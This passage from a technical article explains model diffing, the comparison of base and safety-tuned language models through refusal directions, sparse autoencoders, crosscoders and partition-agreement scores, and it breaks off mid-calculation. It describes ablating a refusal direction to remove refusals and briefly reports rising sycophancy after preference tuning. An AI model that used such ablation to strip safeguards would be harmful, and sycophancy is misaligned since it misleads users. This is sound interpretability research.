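# What safety fine-tuning adds to a model, measured by comparing partitions

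## The question and the background it needs

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A model first spends most of its training learning to predict text. The resulting base model has no settled policy about what it will write and for whom. Developers then train it further on examples of good and bad answers to produce the safety-tuned model that the public uses.

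Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a safety-tuned model from Meta, to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model declined in one sentence and offered to help with something else in the next. A base model given the same request continues the text, and may produce the article, a repeat of the instruction, or sometimes a refusal.

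A base model's response depends heavily on how the request is formatted. Safety-tuned models are prompted with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's instruction ends and the reply begins, and a base model may never have been trained on those markers. When Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, used the chat version's template with the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so they changed the template slightly to label the speakers as user and assistant. For LLaMA 1 7B they used bare speaker labels and left out the usual opening line about a helpful and polite assistant, so that this line would not influence the base model's behaviour.

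The two models in such a pair normally share an architecture, and the tuned one began as a copy of the other. Fine-tuning then changed its weights, and it now refuses the same request. The question is what changed inside the model. Tuning may have added an internal signal that the model lacked before, or it may have strengthened a signal that was already there or switched it on in more situations.

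Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the line-by-line "diffs" programmers use to review code changes. It is appealing partly because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so the change it makes should be smaller and easier to understand than the whole model.

### From base model to safety-tuned model

Pretraining shows the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for everything after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), a current open recipe, follows a typical order: pretraining with two follow-up stages on more selected and longer text, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. Three methods matter most for refusal.

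Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and written responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in a suitable format. For safety, developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes responses, and training shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

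Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts from pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, but it trains the language model on them directly, without a reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For a harmful prompt, the chosen response would be a refusal and the rejected response would comply.

Each of these methods teaches more than refusal. The same runs usually also teach the chat format, the assistant's tone and much else, so a comparison between a base model and a finished release measures all of these changes together. The tuned model in many published comparisons is therefore more accurately called a "chat model" than a "safety-tuned model".

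### Activations and directions

These models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time using many simple units called neurons. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. In most work on refusal, an activation vector is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

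A direction in a layer's activation space is a unit vector, and it can carry meaning when some property of the input, or of the upcoming output, varies along it. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though a gender direction ran through the space. The hypothesis that networks generally store properties this way has a lot of support, and most methods for comparing models rely on it.

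The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Collect activations on a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $B$, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation vector for prompt $t$ at a chosen layer and token. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the direction, and the length is the distance between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each sort and read the activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. That gave them one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 prompts of each sort while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

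The selection step matters because only its check against behaviour shows that the vector is related to refusal. The subtraction alone picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are shorter, or more often about computers, then $r$ will reflect length and topic as well.

A small invented example shows why taking a difference of means in each model doesn't settle the question. Suppose the activation space has three dimensions, and that in the base model harmful prompts average (3, 1, 0) and harmless ones (1, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 0), which points along the first axis. In a simple case of reweighting, tuning moves the harmful average to (6, 1, 0) and leaves the harmless one where it was. The difference becomes (5, 0, 0), which has the same direction but is two and a half times as long.

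But suppose tuning moves the harmful average to (3, 1, 4) instead. The difference is now (2, 0, 4), which points mostly along the third axis. Tuning may have added this direction, or the base model may have already used it for something else, such as apologetic text, and tuning made it active on harmful prompts. The second case would also be reweighting, because the direction already existed. The averages are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an inventory of the directions the base model already uses.

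### More features than dimensions

Such an inventory would be easy to make if a model kept one property per dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give reasons to think it does not. They trained very small networks to compress made-up properties into fewer dimensions, for example five into two, and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were present most of the time, but stored more than two when each was rarely present, by giving them directions that were not at right angles.

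This is called superposition. Its drawback is that when two directions overlap, activity along one looks like faint activity along the other. This causes little trouble when properties are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear units can filter out faint noise. The overlap can also be slight, because a space of 2,000 dimensions holds only 2,000 directions at exact right angles to one another but vastly more at nearly right angles. It is unclear how closely large language models follow the toy networks, a caveat also given in the paper.

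If superposition holds, nobody can read the inventory off the axes, and it has to be estimated. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

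The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has a row for each dictionary entry and scores how strongly that entry is present in the activation $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, producing the sparse code $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has a column for each entry, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those columns weighted by the code. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries with $k$ set to 100. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, that is about 28 entries per dimension. Larger dictionaries have millions of entries, according to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

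A feature is one dictionary entry, consisting of a direction (the decoder column) and a rule for when it is active (the encoder). Much of the dispute about safety tuning is about which part changed. A new direction would require a column that a good dictionary of the base model lacks, while reweighting would change only the codes.

A dictionary only approximates a model's activations, and a second training run on the same model from a different random start yields a somewhat different list of features. A feature may therefore be missing from one of two dictionaries only because of how that dictionary was fitted.

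### Partitions

A partition divides a fixed set of items into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Sorting a pack of cards by suit gives a partition. Red cards and face cards do not form one, because the jack of hearts belongs to both groups and the seven of spades belongs to neither.

Partitions are handy for comparing models because group membership does not depend on coordinates. If the activations of two models sort the same 500 prompts into the same clusters, one can establish this without first working out which axis in one model corresponds to which axis in the other. Several things lend themselves to it:

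- Prompts, grouped by what the model does with them (refuse or answer) or by which activation vectors lie close together.
- Neurons. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, learn an on-off mask over the MLP neurons of a model, which splits them into a small "refusal circuit", trained to refuse when it runs alone, and a complement trained to comply.
- Dictionary features, grouped by subject or by which of them tend to be active together.
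- Dimensions of the activation space, grouped by how they vary together. In the residual stream this grouping depends on the choice of axes, for the reason that rotation gives.
- The list of features itself, sorted into shared, base-only and chat-only.

The last of these needs only a single sorting of a list that covers both models, and that sorting already shows what is new. The others need one grouping in each model and a score for how well the two groupings agree. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort features by comparing the length of each feature's direction vector in the two models, on a scale from 0 (present only in the base model) to 1 (present only in the chat model). They label features up to 0.1 base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0.9 upwards chat-only. Features can fall between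 these ranges, so one has to add a fourth group for them to get a strict partition.

A partition also discards information. Two models can sort the prompts into the same groups while using quite different directions to do it, so matching groups alone cannot establish what safety fine-tuning adds.

### The two answers

Fine-tuning leaves the number of dimensions in the activation space unchanged. The dispute is over whether the base model already used the directions that the safety-tuned model uses to represent harm and prepare a refusal.

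Several groups have argued that fine-tuning adds new directions to a model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary learned from both models, and treated features specific to one model as signs of something learned or forgotten in fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues argue that the original method mislabels many shared features, but they defend a cleaner set of chat-specific features, several of which relate to refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training changes the refusal direction but leaves the truthfulness direction much the same.

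Several papers support the reweighting view. Kissane and colleagues argue that chat tuning mostly strengthens refusal mechanisms formed during pretraining, except in LLaMA 1 7B. Galichin and colleagues describe feature drift, in which old features become active in new contexts or at new strengths. Yu and colleagues argue that weak refusal circuits exist before any alignment training. *Representational Inertia* (2026) cites a parallel outside safety, the argument by Prakash and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text.

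The positions are closer than they sound. Tuning could recruit a thousand old features and add a dozen new ones, and it could do different things in different models. Post-training may also change how a model reads out what it represents. The subtitle of *Represented but misread* (2026) describes this possibility well, but neither side's wording quite captures it. In that case, a direction could be just as active as before on the same prompts while later layers use it differently.

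Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of method, which can bias the answer. Lindsey and colleagues observe that applying a base model's dictionary to the tuned model describes the change as old abstractions used in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes it in terms of abstractions specific to one model. A dictionary trained only on the base model has no entry for anything new, so anything new can appear only as activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

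The answer bears on whether alignment training should be called shallow. The word has several senses, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states one of them as the hypothesis that some post-training changes refusal more readily than it changes broader knowledge and reasoning. Pure reweighting would be consistent with that hypothesis. New directions would mean that tuning had added something to the model, though they could still be easy to disable.

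## Deciding what would count as new, and which models to compare

The same fine-tune can look like a small change or a large one, depending on the measurement. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and compared its activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 22 of 26, the raw activations had a similarity of 0.98. When Chopra passed them through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the resulting codes had a similarity of 0.707.

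Neither figure shows whether the training created a direction, because codes also change when old features become stronger or weaker. We need to define "new" before measuring anything, and there are at least five possible definitions.

### Five meanings of "new"

| Meaning | A direction in the tuned model is new if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the span | no weighted sum of base activations produces it | Creation |
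| Quiet before | base activations have almost no variance along it | Creation, unless the base model used it rarely |
| Unlisted | a dictionary learned on the base model has no entry near it | Creation, if the dictionary is good |
| New inputs | the base model used it, but on different inputs | Reweighting |
| New readers | it was already active, and later layers now respond to it in a way that affects the output | No creation; closer to reweighting |

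Neither label fits "new readers" perfectly, because the direction and its activity stay the same and only the downstream weights differ. This case is evidence against creation, but a tally should list it separately.

A direction outside the span of the original model's activations would be the clearest evidence that fine-tuning created something, but this almost never occurs. The span of a set of vectors is everything that weighted sums of them can reach. In Llama 3.1 8B, any 4,096 activation vectors span the whole activation space if none is a weighted sum of the others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activation vectors from that model's middle layer and computed their singular values, which measure the spread of the data along a set of perpendicular axes. In the residual stream, every singular value was more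 than 1% of the largest. Since none was zero, the activations span the whole space, and no fine-tune could produce a direction outside it.

A small sample gives the opposite error. One token from each of 256 prompts gives vectors that span at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. Almost any direction from the tuned model will then lie partly outside the space they cover, because of the small sample rather than anything about the model.

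Using a dictionary instead of the activations doesn't solve the problem. A dictionary usually has many more entries than the space has dimensions, and if it rebuilds activations well, weighted sums of its entries can produce any direction in the space the activations fill. It is more useful to test whether one entry, or a combination of a few, comes close to a given direction.

The "quiet before" meaning uses variance instead, so it needs a threshold. A common summary of how evenly activations spread is the effective rank. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

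$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions when the spread is even across them, and approaches 1 when a single axis dominates. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream, against about 60% for the outputs of the attention layers. The residual stream therefore has little unused space for a new direction.

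A model can also use directions that have low variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, kept only the ten highest-variance directions in OLMo 2 7B, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.970 to 0.155. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.966. They also found that SFT and DPO spread variance over more directions, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (answers that a program can check) concentrated it again. A variance test would therefore make SFT and DPO appear to add new directions even if the base model already used all of them.

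If "new" means "unlisted", whether a feature counts as new can depend on the method. A feature may be missing from a dictionary only because of the random seed used in training. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, note that when the chat model reuses old features in new contexts, the reuse is hard to detect with a dictionary trained on the chat model alone, whereas a crosscoder learns chat-specific entries for it. The same reuse could therefore go unnoticed with a chat-only dictionary but count as creation with a crosscoder.

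The clearest example of fine-tuning giving a model a new use for a representation the base model already has comes from reasoning models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They fed the same reasoning texts to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to a version fine-tuned for reasoning. For each model, they computed a vector by averaging the layer-10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracting the overall average. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as adding its own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

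The base model therefore had a usable direction but nothing downstream that turned it into backtracking. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. They were still 42 degrees apart, so the other vector could have a component that the base vector lacks. Ward and colleagues also found the direction active across much of the text, including places with no backtracking, and suspect that it is one of several signals involved.

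Du and colleagues ran a related test on factual knowledge. They gave one model a false statement, replaced one of its activations with the other model's activation for a matching true statement, and checked whether the answer moved from "false" to "true". Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of knowledge and developed new ones. The failures could also mean that the base model's later layers don't respond to a direction that exists in both models, so this test alone can't show whether post-training created a new direction or made later layers respond to an existing one.

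*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a small network can add a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the pretrained features intact, and that the number of examples required grows only in proportion to the dimension. Whether safety tuning does this in a large language model has to be tested.

### A worked case

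Suppose activations have three dimensions. On ordinary text, the base model's activations vary along the first two axes, with a variance of 4 on each. The third coordinate is almost always 0, but it is 10 on one token in 10,000, in the middle of an apology. Its variance is about 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, or roughly 0.12% of the total.

Safety tuning now sets the third axis to 10 on every harmful prompt and changes nothing else. In a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the variance along that axis is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25, about three quarters of the total.

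With a variance cut-off of 1%, the third axis counts as new, although it was always within the span because the apologies already had a component along it. A large base dictionary would probably have an entry for it, so the change would count as reweighting, meaning that an old direction is active on new inputs. A small dictionary trained on text with few apologies might have no such entry, and then the direction would count as created.

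Reweighting is the better description, but showing this requires running the base model on apologies, not just on harmful and harmless requests.

Combinations of features cause a different problem, because a dictionary can perfectly rebuild a new direction from old entries. In two dimensions, for example, a base dictionary might have the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). After tuning, harmful prompts produce the activation (3, 4), which is 5 times the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). If a code may use two entries, the dictionary rebuilds this activation exactly, and the change looks like two old features active together. If a code may use only one, the best rebuilt activation is (0, 4), which leaves 9 of the 25 units of squared length unexplained. The nearest entry has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the new direction, so the direction would count as old under a matching rule with a cut-off of 0.7 and as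 new under one with a cut-off of 0.9.

It seems reasonable to say fine-tuning created a direction only if it has no close match in any of several large base-model dictionaries and stays inactive in the base model even on text chosen to activate it.

### Choosing the prompts and the models

The comparison should use activations from both models on the same prompts and at the same tokens. The chat template complicates this, because researchers often read refusal activations at its tokens, which may be unfamiliar to the base model. A difference there may come from the template and have nothing to do with harm. Dumas and colleagues found that template tokens are important in what chat tuning changes, and they list these tokens as one possible reason why a base-model dictionary gave them no interpretable chat-specific features.

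Du and colleagues avoided the template in their knowledge tests by starting each prompt with four solved examples, two true and two false, which show even a base model what sort of answer to give. They also checked their results on facts taken from the fine-tuning data, in case their other test statements were too unlike the post-training data. For refusal, it is sensible to run both models once with the template and once with plain speaker labels, because a direction that differs only under the template is probably about the template.

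The base model may already have some of the behavior that safety tuning is supposed to add. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with layers from the chat version, a few at a time, and asked the hybrids who had trained them. Hybrids with only a few chat layers named ChatGPT and OpenAI, probably because the pretraining data contained text about ChatGPT or written by it. The correct answer, Google, appeared only after the replacement had passed layer 20 to 25. A base model may also learn some refusals from such text, and some base models do refuse harmful requests. If so, a comparison will find less that is new, because part of what people call safety tuning happened during pretraining. With models whose training data is published, such as the Olmo family, researchers can at least search the data for chat transcripts.

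Chopra started with the instruction-tuned release of Gemma 3 1B, so the experiment measured what extra refusal training adds to a model that already had post-training.

That study includes a control that most comparisons lack. Chopra fine-tuned another copy on an equal amount of harmless data, 2,000 grade-school maths problems. At layer 22, the similarity between the codes before and after fine-tuning was 0.708 for the maths run and 0.707 for the safety run. At layer 13, the safety run had moved somewhat further, with a similarity of 0.883 against 0.909 for maths. A third run, on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, had moved further than either at both layers. Evidently, any fine-tune of that size would produce most of the drift. The control is weakened by the use of different prompts for each run, since Chopra measured each on held-out examples of its own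 task. A stricter version would put the same harmful and harmless requests through all the copies.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also produce different models, because the seed fixes the order of the training data, among other things. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1B Llama model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

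Variation between seeds matters less when the effect is large. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares a fine-tune on harmless data with a fine-tune on another dataset, using three seeds for each. The two fine-tunes differed by 0.38 on the paper's measure of bias in the hidden states, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024. Few groups repeat fine-tuning with several seeds, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes to the cost of fine-tuning large models.

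Intermediate checkpoints help separate the stages of post-training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to the final version. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed a difference-of-means direction using 60 harmful prompts, removed it from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction changed almost nothing. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt, and removal reduced refusals. Removal reduced them much more at the later checkpoints, although the directions from SFT onwards were closely aligned with one another.

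This would fit SFT creating a direction and later stages making refusal depend on it more heavily. Labunets warns, however, that the checkpoints differ in data, objective and training history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage. The base model also hardly refuses to begin with, so removing a direction can't reduce its refusals much, and the test can't distinguish a missing direction from one that has no effect on later layers.

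Other behaviours appear at other stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubles at the DPO stage. Comparing only the base model and the final release would not have shown at which stage this increase happened.

One also has to check which model each checkpoint was trained from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces this for 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. The supervised stage of the Instruct model starts from the supervised stage of the Think model, which was trained to write out its reasoning, not from the base model. Subtracting the base model from it would therefore include the effects of reasoning training in the result. Six further checkpoints apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for things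 like maths and code, and could serve as a control for that method. The Llama comparison by Du and colleagues has a similar problem. Their supervised-only model comes from the Tülu project and their final model from Meta, so the two were trained separately from the same base model rather than in consecutive stages.

### The trouble with narrow fine-tunes

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study led by Julian Minder, gives a reason for caution about making one's own safety-tuned model by training a copy only on refusals. This approach is appealing given the complications above, because the difference between the two models would be entirely due to safety training.

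The study covers 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences. Minder's team ran each model and the original it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the difference between their activations at the middle layer, and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens.

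None of this text was related to the fine-tuning, but when the team translated the average differences into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When the team added an average difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The team then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the activation differences and five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent with 50 queries but no activation differences identified it for 39%.

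The team attributes this to overfitting. All the training samples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and substituted the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

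Mixing in pretraining data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 pretraining documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well. Some trace remained in other cases, including the bad-advice models after the team mixed in unrelated chat data.

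The team found no clear trace of this kind when they compared three ordinary base models with their chat versions, though the test was slightly weaker because they had to use a public dataset in place of the companies' own training data. The contrast still suggests that narrow fine-tunes are poor substitutes for chat tuning. A narrow fine-tune adds a nearly constant offset, present even on unrelated text, which can be found by simple subtraction. Refusal has to depend on the input, or the model would refuse everything. A method could therefore be very good at finding what changed in narrow models and still miss what safety tuning does in a real release.

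A set of 2,000 harmful prompts with refusals is narrow in much the same way, because the samples share a theme and a form of answer. Anyone who trains such a model for comparison should mix ordinary data into both the safety run and the harmless control, and check that the safety-tuned copy has still learned to refuse.

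## Grouping the same items in both models and scoring the agreement

After choosing two models and a set of prompts, a researcher can make a quick first comparison by grouping the same items within each model and measuring how well the two groupings agree. This requires no sparse dictionary and no matching of axes between the models. The method has four steps.

1. Fix one set of items, such as 500 prompts, and record both models' activations for them at the same layer and token.
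2. Group the items separately in each model, using the same algorithm, settings and preprocessing.
3. Build a contingency table, with a row for each group in the base model, a column for each group in the tuned model, and in each cell the number of items that belong to both.
4. Compute a score from the table.

The numbering of the groups doesn't affect the score, so the same group can be number 1 in the base model and number 7 in the tuned one.

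The items have to be the same things in both models. Prompts qualify, and so do neurons, because each neuron keeps its place in its layer during tuning, even if it comes to respond to different things. Features from two separately trained dictionaries don't qualify. Entry 300 of one has nothing to do with entry 300 of the other, so the entries have to be matched one to one before anyone can build a table. Running a single dictionary on both models avoids this, though a dictionary trained on the base model would miss anything new in the tuned model.

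### Forming the groups

The simplest method for prompts is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm starts from $k$ random centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The final groups can depend on the random start. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) tested this on the token vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by running k-means five times at each of several values of $k$. Agreement between runs fell as $k$ rose, though it stayed far above chance.

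Density-peak clustering finds regions where activations are concentrated, without needing $k$ in advance. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) applied it to last-token activations for 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The algorithm first estimates the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. In Llama 3 8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension peaked at between 14 and 21, depending on the prompts and the tuning.

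The algorithm then estimates the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour, and treats each local maximum as the centre of a possible group. Some maxima arise by chance from sampling, so the algorithm compares each peak with the densest point on the border of the neighbouring group and merges the two groups if their densities at those points don't differ significantly. Using "the same resolution" in both models therefore means using the same neighbour count and test threshold. The algorithm determines the number of groups, which ranged from under 40 to about 70 in the early layers of Llama 3 8B, depending on the condition.

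Neurons and dictionary features need a different approach, because the interesting question is which of them work together. We can draw a graph with a node for each feature, link features that fire together more often than expected by chance, and run a community detection algorithm to find densely linked clusters. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B and 10 million prompts. They linked neurons by their influence on the next token, which they estimated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability. For each prompt, they kept the five most influential neurons in each layer.

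Raw counts of shared prompts would favour neurons that are influential everywhere, so Shilov and colleagues converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 100,000 of the 10 million prompts. By chance they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31, so 1,300 shared prompts would give a z-score of nearly ten. The team kept pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and ran the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities, at six resolutions, with higher resolutions giving smaller communities. One community consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

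The team's output is not yet a partition, because a neuron can belong to several communities when the six resolutions are pooled, and many neurons belong to none. To score agreement between two models, one has to take each resolution separately and decide what to do with the neurons that have no community. Giving each of these neurons its own group pushes some scores towards 1, because every neuron that is ungrouped in both models then counts as agreement.

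Graphs that span several layers can also inflate the agreement score. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), many of the simpler communities were chains of near-identical features, one per layer, that later layers passed along. The two models' partitions could agree well on such chains regardless of how tuning had affected refusal. Building a separate graph for each layer is safer.

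### Dividing the activation space itself

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, partition the dimensions of the activation space using neighbour distance minimisation, which learns a rotation of the space and then divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Each block spans a subspace orthogonal to all the others.

The method relies on many properties being mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". A model can therefore store such alternatives in superposition within a single subspace, but it benefits from keeping independent properties at right angles.

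Suppose a model stores three possible topics as three arrows in a plane, and two kinds of request along a line perpendicular to that plane. Every activation is the sum of one topic arrow and one request arrow, each of varying length. If one looks only at the plane, all the activations fall along three arrows, so each has a close neighbour. If one pairs the request line with one axis of the topic plane instead, the combinations spread out over the new plane and the neighbours move apart. Good subspaces should therefore have short distances between neighbours, and the method looks for the rotation $R$ that minimises

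$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of rotated activation $n$ that lies in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that subspace. To set the subspace sizes, the algorithm starts with small, equal subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information (how much the contents of one help predict those of the other) stays above a threshold.

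Huang and Hahn tested this on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had located specific information, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one subspace), their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for a random rotation.

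They also applied the method to Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, but used versions without post-training, so these experiments don't compare a base model with a chat model. Such a comparison would need an adjustment because each model gets its own rotation, so the rotated coordinates are not the same items in both models. Each cell of the contingency table could instead hold the overlap between a subspace from each model, computed as the sum of squared cosines between their axes. Each row would then add up to the dimension of one of the base model's subspaces, as it would with ordinary counts.

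The size of the subspaces is a bigger obstacle. The published runs started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so a single refusal direction would sit inside a much larger block. Safety fine-tuning could therefore add that direction without changing the partition.

### Twelve prompts, scored

A small example shows how the scores behave. Take 12 prompts on two topics, six on chemistry and six on computing, with three harmful prompts in each topic. The base model groups them by topic, giving groups of 6 and 6. Now consider two possible outcomes of safety tuning:

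- Each topic splits by harm, giving four groups of 3.
- All the harmful prompts pool into one group of 6, and the harmless ones remain in two groups of 3, one for each topic.

The number of groups changes in both cases, so k-means with a fixed $k$ could not produce either of them. Density peaks could.

The Rand index is the share of pairs of items on which the two groupings agree, by putting the pair together in both or apart in both. There are $\binom{12}{2} = 66$ pairs. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that are together in the base model, $B$ the number together in the tuned model, $S$ the number together in both, and $D$ the number apart in both. Then

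$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{S + D}{\binom{N}{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance agreement using $E$, the average value of $S$ when the items are shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes.

In the first outcome, each base group of 6 contains 15 pairs, so $A = 30$. Each tuned group of 3 contains 3 pairs, so $B = 12$. All of those 12 pairs were also together in the base model, so $S = 12$, which leaves $D = 36$. The Rand index is $48/66 = 0.73$. For the ARI, $E = 30 \times 12/66 = 5.45$, and

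$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{12 - 5.45}{21 - 5.45} = 0.42$$

In the second outcome, the pooled group adds 15 pairs to the 6 in the small groups, so $B = 21$. Only 12 of these were together before, because the other 9 pair a harmful chemistry prompt with a harmful computing prompt. That gives $S = 12$, $D = 27$ and a Rand index of $39/66 = 0.59$. With $E = 30 \times 21/66 = 9.55$,

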